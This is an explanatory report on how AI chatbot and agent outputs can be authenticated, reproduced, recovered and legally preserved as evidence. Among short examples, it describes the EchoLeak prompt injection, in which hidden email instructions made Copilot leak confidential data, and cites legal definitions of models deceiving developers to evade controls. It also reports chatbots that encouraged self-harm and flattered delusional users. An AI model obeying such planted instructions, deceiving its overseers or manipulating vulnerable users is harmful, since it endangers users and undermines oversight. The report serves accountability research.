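The method doesn't require the company's cooperation, which makes it attractive for private chats that public archives can't reach. Even a month later, if the conversation is still in the user's account, the user can reload it in a notarised session and prove that the company's server still presents it as part of their history. If the user can create a share link, it is simpler to have an archive capture that page while the link works.

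The proof depends on the notary's independence. If the notary and the user collude, they have the complete keys between them and can invent any answer. A university or newspaper with no stake in the dispute would be a reasonable choice, unlike the user's lawyer. *A Comprehensive Review of TLSNotary Protocol* (2024) describes an alternative in which the person who needs convincing takes the notary's place. A reporter could do this with a source and be sure of the result, but readers would then have to trust the reporter.

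The user can also black out parts of the transcript before showing it. This protects login details and medical history, but it also makes it easier to stage an output, because the hidden part might contain the instruction "reply only with the following sentence". A checker should insist on seeing every earlier message in the conversation. Even then, custom instructions may be on a separate page, which needs its own notarised session.

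Finally, the proof shows only what a particular server sent. For Moffatt, proof that Air Canada's website had displayed the words would have been enough, whoever had written the software. A researcher who wants to know which company's model the chatbot used would need further evidence. Similarly, a notarised page from X would not show whether Grok or an employee wrote a reply.

### Running the prompt again

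If an output has no mark and no notary has attested to it, a researcher can give the system the same prompt and see whether it produces the same kind of output. This needs no permission and costs little, but people often misread the results.

Suppose that a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 tries. If a researcher asks 500 times, the chance of never seeing it is

$$0.999^{500} \approx 0.61$$

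So 500 harmless answers are the most likely result even though the screenshot is genuine. For a 95% chance of seeing the dangerous answer at least once, the number of tries $n$ must satisfy $0.999^{n} \le 0.05$, which gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995$$

| True rate of the harmful answer | Chance that 500 tries all miss it | Tries needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
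| 1 in 100 | 0.7% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 61% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 29,956 |

Researchers can also use the calculation to put an upper limit on the rate of harmful answers. If 500 tries produce none, they can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.6%. At a rate of 0.6%, a system that gets the same question a million times would still give about 6,000 harmful answers.

All of this assumes that the tries are independent and that each uses the same model, settings and context as the original. The settings include the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. The context includes the system prompt, earlier messages, anything the chatbot remembers about the user, and any web pages it looked up. If any of these differs, the rate in the test may be zero even though the original rate was high. If Grok was echoing hateful threads in July 2025, as xAI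 said, the same question in an empty chat could have produced harmless answers every time.

The researcher must also decide in advance what counts as a match. Requiring identical wording is usually too strict, and it's better to count any answer that gives the same dangerous advice. If an answer involves 40 free choices of words and the model makes each one the same way 80% of the time, the identical text will appear with probability $0.8^{40}$, or about once in 7,500 tries, even if every answer gives that advice. A researcher who rewords the prompt until something bad appears should report every attempt, since a single hit after thousands of variations is weak evidence of what ordinary users see.

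Reproducing the output in a test shows that the system could have produced it, which rebuts any claim that it never could. If the harmful answer appears in a third of tries, an otherwise credible screenshot becomes quite believable. The test doesn't show that the system gave that answer to that person on that day. A forger can run the same test first and base the fake on the result.

### Why identical runs can differ

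Even with the randomness switched off, the same prompt can produce different answers. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result very slightly. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A busy server may group the calculations differently from one moment to the next. If two candidate words are almost tied, this tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

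*LLM-42* (2026) proposes a way to remove this variation. The system writes at normal speed, while a verifier regularly recalculates the latest stretch of text in a consistent way. If the two versions differ, the system returns to the last verified text and continues from there. The same model, prompt and settings then always produce the same answer.

*DiFR* (2025) instead tolerates the noise. A model's "random" choices come from a seed, a starting number that determines the whole sequence. A checker who has the seed and a trusted copy of the model can predict almost every token and count how often the output differs. With 300 tokens of output, the method could detect that a provider had compressed the model's weights to 4 bits each to save money, scoring above 0.999 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

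The method is for customers who doubt their provider, but it could also settle disputes about old outputs. If a company logs the seed, model version and full context of each conversation, an auditor could rerun a disputed one and compare the result with the screenshot word by word. An invented sentence would differ from the rerun almost at once. The auditor would need the company to have kept the log and to provide a copy of the model or supervised access to it, along with some assurance that the company hadn't altered the log.

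### Testing which model is answering

A rerun is informative only if it uses the right model, and the name on the service doesn't guarantee that. Providers sometimes substitute a cheaper or modified version without telling customers. Several groups have developed statistical tests for such substitutions that use only the service's inputs and outputs.

*Model Equality Testing* (2024) compares two samples of answers. The tester sends the same prompts many times to the suspect service and to a trusted copy of the model, and measures how much the two sets of answers differ. The tester then pools the answers and repeatedly splits them at random into two new sets. If all the answers came from the same model, the new sets should differ by about as much as the original ones did. If the original difference is much larger, the answers probably came from different models.

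Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, compare a service's answers one at a time with those of an authentic model on the tester's own computer. For each prompt, the tester gives the answers a numerical score and finds where the service's answer ranks among the local ones. If the service uses the authentic model, the ranks should be spread evenly over many prompts. A cluster at one end points to a different model. The queries look like ordinary use, so it is harder for a dishonest provider to spot the test and send it to the real model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines this way of evading tests and another, in which the provider mixes real and substitute answers to weaken the evidence.

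Honest providers also run the same model in slightly different ways, and a test that is too sensitive will wrongly flag them. The test in *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) is designed to allow for this. It stayed within its false alarm limit on all 26 ordinary honest services tested, and it detected a provider that substituted another model 10% of the time with only a few hundred requests and a few cents in API charges.

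Anyone who accesses a model through a reseller risks being served a different one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. It applied model equality testing to three of them, using eight model configurations and four sets of questions. With a 5% false-alarm rate and up to 32 comparisons, one or two failures would be expected by chance even if every reseller were honest. But one reseller's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both failed on the same two sets of questions, and a separate fingerprinting method also found discrepancies, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Researchers should therefore run tests through the developer's official API, and be equally cautious about attributing a harmful output to GPT-5 just because a product claims to use it.

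According to the same audit, passing such a test doesn't certify a service, because the comparison covers only the prompts in the sample. The tests also describe the service only at the time of testing. They can't identify the model behind one old answer, because a single answer is far too little text for these statistics.

### Updates and retired models

All these comparisons require access to the original system. Anyone can keep an open model's weights and run it years later, but outsiders can usually reach a closed model only through the company's live service, which can change without notice. If a researcher can't reproduce an output after a change like Google's to AI Overviews, that result is evidence only about the new system.

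Saved outputs can partly replace the missing model. Suppose that a researcher sends a chatbot the same 50 prompts every week, ten times each, and keeps the answers with timestamps. If a scandal breaks, they can repeat the set the same day and run an equality test against the previous week's answers. A clear difference would show that the system's behaviour had changed, even if the company denied it, but not whether the model, the system prompt or a filter was responsible. The researcher should use the same product as the public, since the API may not have the same instructions.

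Once a company retires a model, no one can rerun it unless the company keeps the weights and lets someone use them. Anyone who had saved enough of Grok 3's answers could use an equality test to confirm that the old name now leads to a different model, but they could no longer find out how often Grok 3 would have repeated a particular slur. OpenAI has discontinued its video product Sora and has exempted some API models, including sora-2, from marking because they are near retirement. Researchers may soon be unable to trace outputs to such models either by looking for a mark or by rerunning the model.

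Companies usually announce retirement dates in advance, so a researcher with a disputed output can run the full 3,000 tries while the model is still available. They should save every answer, including the harmless ones, along with the exact model name, the settings and the complete prompt. After the model is retired, other researchers can use these records to estimate the rate of harmful answers themselves or to apply a different definition of "harmful".

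## How can private conversations and agent logs be recovered from users?

Researchers can save a bot's public posts themselves, but most people use AI systems in private, and the user often has the only copy of the output outside the company. Users delete chats, lose phones and close accounts, so researchers have to find them quickly and help them make a good copy.

### Exports and access requests

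Most large chatbot services let users download their history. ChatGPT's export is a zip file whose main part, conversations.json, gives the author, time and ID of each message and usually the name of the model that answered. It also keeps the earlier versions of questions the user reworded and answers the user asked to have redone. The file may include the user's custom instructions, but it doesn't include the company's system prompt, chats the user has deleted, or temporary chats, which never enter the history.

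An export is far more complete than a screenshot but just as easy to forge, because it is a text file that the user can edit without leaving a trace. A researcher can sit with the user during the download, then hash the file and have the hash timestamped within minutes. The researcher can then vouch that the file came straight from the company's server.

People in the European Union can also demand their data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 15 entitles them to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, normally within a month, though the company can take two more months for a complex request. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled in *FT v DW*, a patient's dispute with a dentist, that the first copy is free and that the person doesn't have to give a reason, so a user can ask purely to gather evidence. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed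 letting companies refuse requests that abuse the right for purposes other than data protection, which could make it harder to obtain data as evidence.

Article 20 of the GDPR lets people receive their data in a machine-readable format, but it covers only data they "provided" to the company. That includes a user's prompts but may exclude the chatbot's answers. Article 15 is a better basis for requesting the answers, and it applies if they relate to the user. Advice about the user's own illness almost certainly does, but a log of an agent deleting a firm's database may contain little personal data.

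A user who files an access request may obtain material that the export tool leaves out, such as safety warnings the company attached to the account. The company can withhold parts that would expose trade secrets, and would probably withhold its system prompt for that reason. It only has to hand over data it still holds. OpenAI normally erases deleted chats within 30 days, so a user who requests a chat two months after deleting it will probably get nothing, unless a court has ordered the company to keep its logs.

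### Share links

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, collected AI transcripts that people had posted on X as screenshots and share links. They write that share links "cannot be doctored or faked", but they didn't test this. Their list of ways that transcripts can mislead includes only one kind of forgery, doctored screenshots.

A shared chat link is reliable evidence of the words on the page, because the company hosts the page and the user can't rewrite the chatbot's answer. Anyone who opens the link sees what the company has stored. The reader needs to open the link and check that the address belongs to the company, because a screenshot of a shared chat is as easy to fake as any other screenshot.

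But a user can still stage a conversation and share it through a genuine link:

- The page may not show custom instructions or the chatbot's memory of earlier chats. A user could write "always threaten my landlord" in the settings, ask an innocent question about rent and share the result.
- The page normally shows one version of each answer. If one answer in 100 is harmful, a user who regenerates it 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful version, and can share only that one.
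- The page stops at the point where the user shared it, so a correction in the next message may be missing.
- If the user was talking to a customised chatbot, its builder may have given it instructions that readers can't see.

An export of the same conversation would show the regenerated answers, any later correction, and perhaps the custom instructions. A researcher should therefore ask for both, along with a recording of the user's settings and memory pages.

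The user or the company can revoke a share link at any time, so the researcher should also have a public archive save the page immediately.

In mid-2025 archives saved many such pages without the users' knowledge. ChatGPT users who created a share link could also tick a box that let search engines list the chat. The Washington Times (2025) reports that Fast Company found nearly 4,500 of these conversations through Google. OpenAI withdrew the option on 31 July after a growing number of privacy complaints, according to Morris (2025) in *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google*. According to Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won’t show up on Google anymore*, OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, pointed out that users had to choose a chat and then tick the box, but he accepted that the feature made accidental sharing too easy. Willison (2025), in *The ChatGPT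 sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy preferences*, also concludes that a substantial number of people had published private chats by mistake.

OpenAI withdrew the search option but kept share links, and Search Engine Land reports that it was working to get the listed chats out of search results. The marketing firm Growtika says that Google complied but that, by the firm's own count, the Internet Archive had already saved more than 100,000 shared chats (*ChatGPT Chats Were Indexed, Then Removed From Search, But Still Remain Online* (2025)). That count could be right even though Fast Company found far fewer, because a search engine shows only some of the pages it has listed, and an archive's crawler can save any publicly posted share link, whether or not the user chose the search option. A researcher whose source has revoked a link should therefore look for its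 exact address in the archive.

### Donated conversations

Researchers can also ask many users to donate their histories. The largest such study of chatbot-related delusions is *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran an online survey from September 2025 to January 2026 for people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them, and advertised it through public announcements, a private social media site and word of mouth. The Human Line Project, a nonprofit support group, passed on other logs after removing identifying details.

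The team excluded logs that were not in English, were hard to process (such as image files), or had no signs of delusion. This left 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people. The median conversation had 14 messages, but the mean was about 82, so a minority of very long conversations contain much of the material.

The researchers read samples of the logs, wrote 28 labels for user and chatbot behaviour, and had Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, apply them to every message. The model labelled 15.5% of users' messages as delusional. It labelled 21.2% of the chatbots' messages as implying that the chatbot was sentient, and 37.5% as ascribing grand significance to the user or the conversation. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was an estimated 7.4 times more likely to do the same within the next three messages.

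Two researchers checked every message that the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged as suicidal but only 82 of the 133 flagged as violent. After suicidal messages, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%. The other labels are less certain. In a sample of 560 messages, the model agreed with the human majority 77.9% of the time. Agreement was barely better than chance on the label for a chatbot misrepresenting its abilities.

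The paper gives two different figures for how often the chatbot encouraged violent thoughts, 33.3% and 17%. The 17% may be an error, since it nearly matches the 16.7% of cases in which the chatbot discouraged violence. Outsiders can't check by counting the messages themselves, because the team won't release the full logs, to protect the participants. Studies of private chats will often have this problem. A second team under the same confidentiality rules could recount the disputed messages.

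The percentages also don't apply to chatbot users in general, because everyone in the sample had reported harm and the team had excluded logs that showed no delusions. People who still believe what a chatbot told them have little reason to volunteer, and people who deleted their chats have nothing to donate. The donated logs often covered only part of a person's chat history. The team couldn't tell which model had answered nine of the 19 participants, so it would be hard to show whether a later model had fixed the problem.

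Authenticity is less of a worry because journalists had investigated some of the cases and confirmed real-life events that the logs described. This makes it unlikely that the logs were entirely made up, though it doesn't verify individual messages. Removing names changes a file's hash, so a group that collects such logs should hash each original first and keep that original sealed.

Written accounts can cover more people than logs do. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) draws on 185 reports, some of them second-hand, but gives the month the harm began for only 86. Logs let a researcher see whether the user or the chatbot first raised an idea, which people may misremember. *DelusionEval* (2026) adds that tests of chatbots need long, realistic conversations with vulnerable users, because general collections of chats don't cover what happens in such conversations.

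### Traces on phones and computers

If a user has deleted a chat or lost access to their account, their device may still have parts of the conversation. Apps often keep recent messages in a local database and store copies of images, and a backup may preserve both after the user deletes them. When a program deletes a file, the computer often marks the space as free without erasing it, so a specialist may be able to recover the contents until new data overwrites them. This is much harder on modern phones, which encrypt their storage.

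Chatbot apps leave traces on a user's computer, which forensic researchers have mostly studied to help investigate crimes by the user. *Digital Forensic Investigation of the ChatGPT Windows Application* (2025), for example, aims to identify and recover that app's traces because people might misuse ChatGPT. A user could use the same techniques to prove what the chatbot told them.

Better security can make conversations stored on a user's computer harder to recover. In July 2024 the developer Pedro José Pereira Vieito showed that ChatGPT's Mac app stored conversations as plain text that any other program could read. OpenAI soon encrypted them, which protected users from spyware but means that an investigator with a copy of the disk now needs the key to read them.

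### Benavides v. Tesla

The most thoroughly documented recovery of AI records from a device followed a fatal car crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone, bent to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. The car hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

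After a crash, these cars bundle their camera and sensor data into a "snapshot" and send it to Tesla, which can use it to make a video of what the system detected. Tesla told the victims' lawyers that it had never received the full snapshot. Most of the dates below come from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025):

- **25 April 2019:** The car sent the snapshot to Tesla. Tesla's server confirmed receipt and the car automatically marked its own copy for deletion, according to Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*.
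- **June 2019:** A police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him that the data was corrupted.
- **May 2023:** The victims' lawyers began asking Tesla for the crash data and video.
- **August 2024:** They obtained the computers from the Florida Highway Patrol.
- **30 October 2024:** Both sides inspected the computers. The lawyers' experts then recovered the whole snapshot and found the record of its transmission to Tesla.
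- **14 April 2025:** The court ordered Tesla to pay the costs of the search.

The expert who found the data, a hacker known online as greentheonly, had spent years taking Autopilot computers apart. Tesla had proposed switching the computer on to see what it held. He objected strongly, because starting it could trigger updates that would overwrite the deleted data. Some of the data may already have been overwritten this way in 2019. The service technician denied powering up the Autopilot computer, but Tesla later acknowledged that the computer had transmitted data that day.

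The hacker instead copied the contents directly from the chip while Jason Lewis, a former Secret Service specialist, watched each step. Lewis then made four identical copies so that each party had one (Kushner, 2026, *Paint It Black*). This protected the evidence from a charge of tampering because Tesla could compare its copy with the one the lawyers used.

Tesla admitted that the snapshot had been on its servers all along and said its searches had missed it. The victims' lawyers accused it of hiding and trying to destroy the data. Judge Beth Bloom found negligence but not enough evidence of deliberate withholding or destruction. A Tesla manager had testified that someone at the company had probably deleted the server copy, most likely in a large batch. This testimony is hard to reconcile with Tesla's admission, unless the deletion removed only some of the data or an index to it. Suspicions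 of deletion can also be wrong. In a separate Autopilot case near Houston, lawyers alleged that Tesla had probably deleted data but later found that it hadn't, according to a correction to Kushner's article.

The two sides still disputed who was to blame after the data was recovered. The video showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. The victims' lawyers argued that Autopilot should have warned McGee, while Tesla argued that he would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible, and the company's share came to $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla's appeal was still pending in July.

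This success would be hard to repeat. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access and that he couldn't extract the same data from a crash today. The car also ran its AI on board, whereas most chatbots run on the company's servers, so a user's phone is unlikely to hold comparable data.

### Agent logs

Coding agents usually leave more on the user's computer than chatbots do. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has kept a transcript of each session in a hidden folder and, by default, deleted each transcript after 30 days. OpenAI's Codex has kept similar files. These files typically record the user's requests, the agent's replies, the commands it ran and their results, with timestamps. It is safest to copy them to another machine straight away, since an agent can damage the computer it works on. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan,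 2025) mentions an agent that made its user's computer unusable.

The user can edit these logs, so a researcher needs something to compare them with. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) points out that the companies that provide an agent's tools can keep logs too. If an agent wipes a cloud-hosted database, the cloud company may have recorded the command, the time and the access key. Neither the user nor the AI company can normally alter that record. If the agent and the user shared a key, the record won't show which of them gave the command, so it's wise to give each agent its own key.

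Ezell and colleagues list what an investigator needs to explain an incident. They look for causes in the system's design, the circumstances of the task and the agent's handling of it. The table applies their list to someone who uses a closed agent, one whose model runs only on the company's servers. The answers in the right-hand column are a general assessment and do not come from Ezell and colleagues.

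| What a complete record needs | Can the user supply it? |
|---|---|
| The user's requests | Yes |
| The agent's answers and actions | Usually |
| Times and session or conversation IDs | Usually |
| Emails, files and web pages that the agent read | Partly, since web pages may have changed |
| Tools, permissions, account settings and installed software | Mostly |
| The state of each tool before and after, such as the contents of a shopping cart | Partly |
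| The model's reasoning | Only what the company displays, often a summary |
| The system prompt | Only if the company publishes it |
| The exact model version | Often the name, rarely the exact build |
| The random seed | Never, unless the service lets users set or see it |
| Logs from filters and other software on the company's servers | Never |
| Training records and internal change logs | Never |
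| Access to the original model and the server software around it | Never |

EchoLeak, a flaw that security researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows why investigators may need records that users don't have. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data without the user clicking anything. A victim could give investigators the email and perhaps Copilot's answer. But Ezell and colleagues note that the public information doesn't show whether Copilot mistook the hidden text for a user's request or recognised it as malicious and obeyed anyway. To find out, investigators would need the model's reasoning and the intermediate prompts, and even then the written reasoning might not reflect how the model reached its decision. They would also need Microsoft's internal change logs to judge whether its fix was adequate.

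OpenAI can look up the logs of a conversation from its ID, so a user should save the ID and include it in any complaint. They should also complain early, before the company deletes the logs. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Some business customers have agreements under which OpenAI or Anthropic normally stores no inputs or outputs. If an agent fails at one of those businesses, the customer's own log may be the only record of what it did.

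## When must a company keep its own records and let outsiders see them?

The company that runs an AI system has hidden instructions, filter logs and change history that users can't supply. Outsiders' chances of studying these records depend on whether the company must keep them, whether it must disclose them, and to whom. Most rules cover only one or two of these points. For example, a regulator can require a company to keep a log without giving researchers access to it, and a company can report an incident on time and then delete the conversation that caused it.

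### The order to keep Grok's records

Around the end of 2025, Grok gained an "edit image" button that let X users alter other people's photos with requests such as "remove her clothes" (LexisNexis). Some of the photos showed children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an outside estimate of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. On 5 January 2026, the European Commission condemned the images as unlawful. On 8 January, it used its powers under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, to order X to retain all internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026.

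The order extended one from January 2025, and accounts of that earlier order differ. Digital Watch's *EU instructs X to keep all Grok chatbot records* says it covered documents about X's recommender system, the software that chooses which posts people see. GDN Online's *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents* says it covered algorithms and the dissemination of illegal content. Some of the antisemitic posts that xAI deleted in July 2025 may have broken hate-speech laws in countries such as Germany. X may therefore already have had to keep records of them if the earlier order covered illegal content, but probably not if it covered only the recommender system. The 2026 order could protect only the records X still had when it received the order.

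The Commission had not yet opened an investigation into Grok when it issued the order, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok*. The Commission wanted to make sure the documents would exist if it needed them. It opened a formal investigation on 26 January, which still had no outcome when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December. The retention order runs until 31 December, and the Commission doesn't seem to have announced an extension. X would run a serious legal risk if it destroyed evidence during an open investigation, but an explicit order is safer. A researcher who wants the records to survive should ask the Commission to renew the order before it expires.

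The order gives researchers no access. The Commission can ask X for the documents, but its officials must keep business secrets confidential, and the public will probably see only a redacted decision. French prosecutors searched X's Paris offices in February 2026, so they didn't have to rely on X to choose the relevant files. Researchers can't see that evidence either while the case continues.

X also has to publish yearly reports on the risks of its service. Vergnolle found that none of the three so far mentions Grok as a risk. She argues that they should cover the chatbot, either as part of X or as a related system. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Outsiders learn little from such reports if the company can leave out the product that caused the trouble.

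### Laws on logs and incident reports

Some statutes apply without a special order. The table gives their main duties and their dates as of December 2026.

| Law | Applies from | What the company must keep | What it must disclose | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 | Automatic logs, for at least six months | Serious incidents; logs on request | National authorities |
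| EU AI Act, the most powerful general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Documentation of serious incidents | Information about those incidents | The Commission's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Unredacted versions of its published safety documents, for five years | "Critical safety incidents" | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Broadly as in California | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | A new office in the state's financial regulator |
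| DSA, Article 40 | October 2025 for non-public data | Nothing extra | Data that a regulator requests for a research project | Approved researchers |

The AI Act's logging rules would be the most useful to an investigator, but they cover only "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores people's credit. Most public chatbots and image generators are not in that category. In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems such as hiring and credit-scoring software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as machinery.

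Article 73 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, within 10 days if someone has died, and within 2 days if the incident is widespread or disrupts critical infrastructure. Serious incidents include serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Before informing the authorities, the provider must not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

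This resembles the rule against disturbing the scene of an accident, but it is much weaker. The provider has to notify the authorities but doesn't need their permission. The rule protects the system but doesn't mention its outputs, so a company could still delete posts. It also refers only to alterations made during an investigation, and a company could argue that an urgent fix isn't part of one. If Article 73 had applied to Grok in July 2025, xAI could probably have removed the posts and changed the bot's instructions the same day, as long as it told the authorities first.

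A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those that took the most computing power to train. Their developers must document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. Developers who sign the safety chapter of a voluntary code of practice, as xAI did, promise to keep that documentation for at least five years. However, a company's account of an incident may leave out the full conversation, and the AI Office doesn't publish the reports.

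California's SB 53 sets a much higher threshold for reporting. It covers four kinds of event:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour.

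Developers would probably not have to report a chatbot that recommends a fatal dose to one person, or one that undresses people in photos. They have 15 days to report incidents that do qualify, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary each year, so researchers will learn roughly what kinds of incident companies reported, but not which outputs were involved. New York's RAISE Act is largely similar but has a shorter deadline. Neither law requires a company to keep ordinary chat logs.

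### Research access under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the DSA is the only one of these laws written for researchers. It applies to online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, and gives two kinds of access. Researchers, including those at nonprofits, can get data that is already public on the platform. That doesn't help with a deleted post. For non-public data they need approval, which works as follows:

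1. The researcher applies to a national regulator. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data, and promise to publish their results free of charge.
2. The project must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content, or the measures that platforms take against them.
3. If the regulator in the platform's home country approves, it sends the platform a formal request that names the data.
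4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would endanger security or trade secrets. The regulator decides.

The Commission's detailed rules list archives of moderated content as an example of data that researchers may request. So a researcher could ask X for the Grok posts that X removed in July 2025, if X kept them. But Article 40 doesn't require a platform to keep anything for future applicants, and the regulator can take 80 working days to act on an application. If a company permanently erased removed material after 30 days, as OpenAI normally does with deleted chats, a researcher who applied the day after a removal could wait about 16 weeks for the regulator's formal request. By then, the data would have been gone for nearly 12 weeks.

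X has a poor record on the simpler kind of access. In December 2025 the Commission fined it 120 million euros, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan for meeting its transparency duties and gave it six months to comply, according to Novinky.cz's *Brusel přitvrzuje vůči síti X* (2026). X and Musk are asking an EU court to annul the December 2025 decision. The US government has applied to intervene on their side, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026).

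Until recently, Article 40 covered chatbots only if they were part of a large platform. The Commission has now added ChatGPT to the services subject to the DSA's strictest rules (Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*). Those duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company. Researchers could then try to get data about private ChatGPT answers. Regulators will probably be cautious about releasing conversations that contain medical or other personal details, so researchers seem more likely to receive statistics or heavily edited samples than full transcripts.

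### Lawsuits

American courts can force a company to keep and disclose far more. Once a company can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, it has to preserve the relevant evidence, even if it would normally delete it. Lawyers call the resulting instruction to staff a litigation hold. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge who hears that electronic records have disappeared works through these questions:

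1. Did the company have a duty to preserve the records when it lost them?
2. Did it lose them because it failed to take reasonable steps?
3. Is it impossible to restore them or replace them from another source?
4. If all three answers are yes, did the loss harm the other side's case? The judge can then order measures to repair the harm, such as letting the jury hear evidence about the loss.
5. Did the company intend to deprive the other side of the evidence? Only then can the judge tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable, or decide the whole case against the company.

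Intent is hard to prove, and the victims' lawyers in the Key Largo crash case couldn't prove it against Tesla. A company that lets an automatic deletion schedule run for too long may therefore escape the heaviest penalties.

An injured user's lawyer can write to the company at once, give the conversation ID and the time, and ask it to suspend deletion. After that, the company can hardly say it didn't foresee a lawsuit. A letter from a researcher who has no legal claim of their own doesn't normally create a duty to keep the records.

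The largest known order to preserve chatbot outputs came in a copyright suit that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI. The publishers suspected that some users who got ChatGPT to reproduce paywalled articles were deleting the evidence. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order covered the free version of ChatGPT, most paid versions, and business customers of the API unless OpenAI had agreed to store none of their data. OpenAI objected that it had promised users it would delete their data and that the order was far broader than the case needed. A district judge upheld the order in June.

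OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that Judge Wang approved in October. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, and to continue preserving logs from certain accounts that the publishers had identified. So some conversations from spring and summer 2025 that users thought they had deleted probably outlasted newer ones. OpenAI preserved them only for the lawsuit, so someone studying dangerous medical advice, for example, doesn't gain access to them.

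The parties then argued about which conversations OpenAI had to disclose. The publishers originally wanted 120 million, and OpenAI offered a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant chats, saying that more than 99.99% had nothing to do with the case. The publishers said they needed the whole sample to measure how often ChatGPT copied their work, and to test OpenAI's claim that they had manipulated the chatbot into doing so. Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million with identifying details removed, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. The logs go to the publishers' lawyers and experts, who must keep them confidential.

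A sample of this size is excellent for measuring rates. If one conversation in 100,000 contained a certain kind of harmful answer, the sample would include about 200 examples. But the sample is almost useless for finding a particular deleted answer, because OpenAI had tens of billions of logs. Even if there were only 20 billion, any one conversation would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in the sample.

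Wrongful-death suits can depend on a single user's conversations. Adam Raine, 16, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents found his ChatGPT history on his phone. They sued OpenAI that August. According to their complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did, and OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but did not end the conversations. The parents argue that the company released the model before it was safe and that the chatbot discouraged Adam from turning to his family.

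OpenAI replied that the complaint quotes selected parts of the chats, and it gave the court the full transcripts under seal. It says they show that ChatGPT directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help. It also says he had been at risk for years before he used the product, and that he violated its terms by getting around its safeguards. Both sides' figures could be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline a hundred times and still give dangerous answers in between. Judging which pattern dominated would require the sealed transcripts.

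In another case, the people suing didn't have the full log. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself in August 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT about his belief that people were plotting against him. Her estate sued OpenAI in December. It had only the parts of the chats that Soelberg had posted in online videos, and it accused OpenAI of withholding the rest, including chats from the days before the killing. OpenAI said it would review the complaint. The estate couldn't use the ordinary export tool because the account was Soelberg's. People harmed by someone else's chatbot use may have to sue to see the log.

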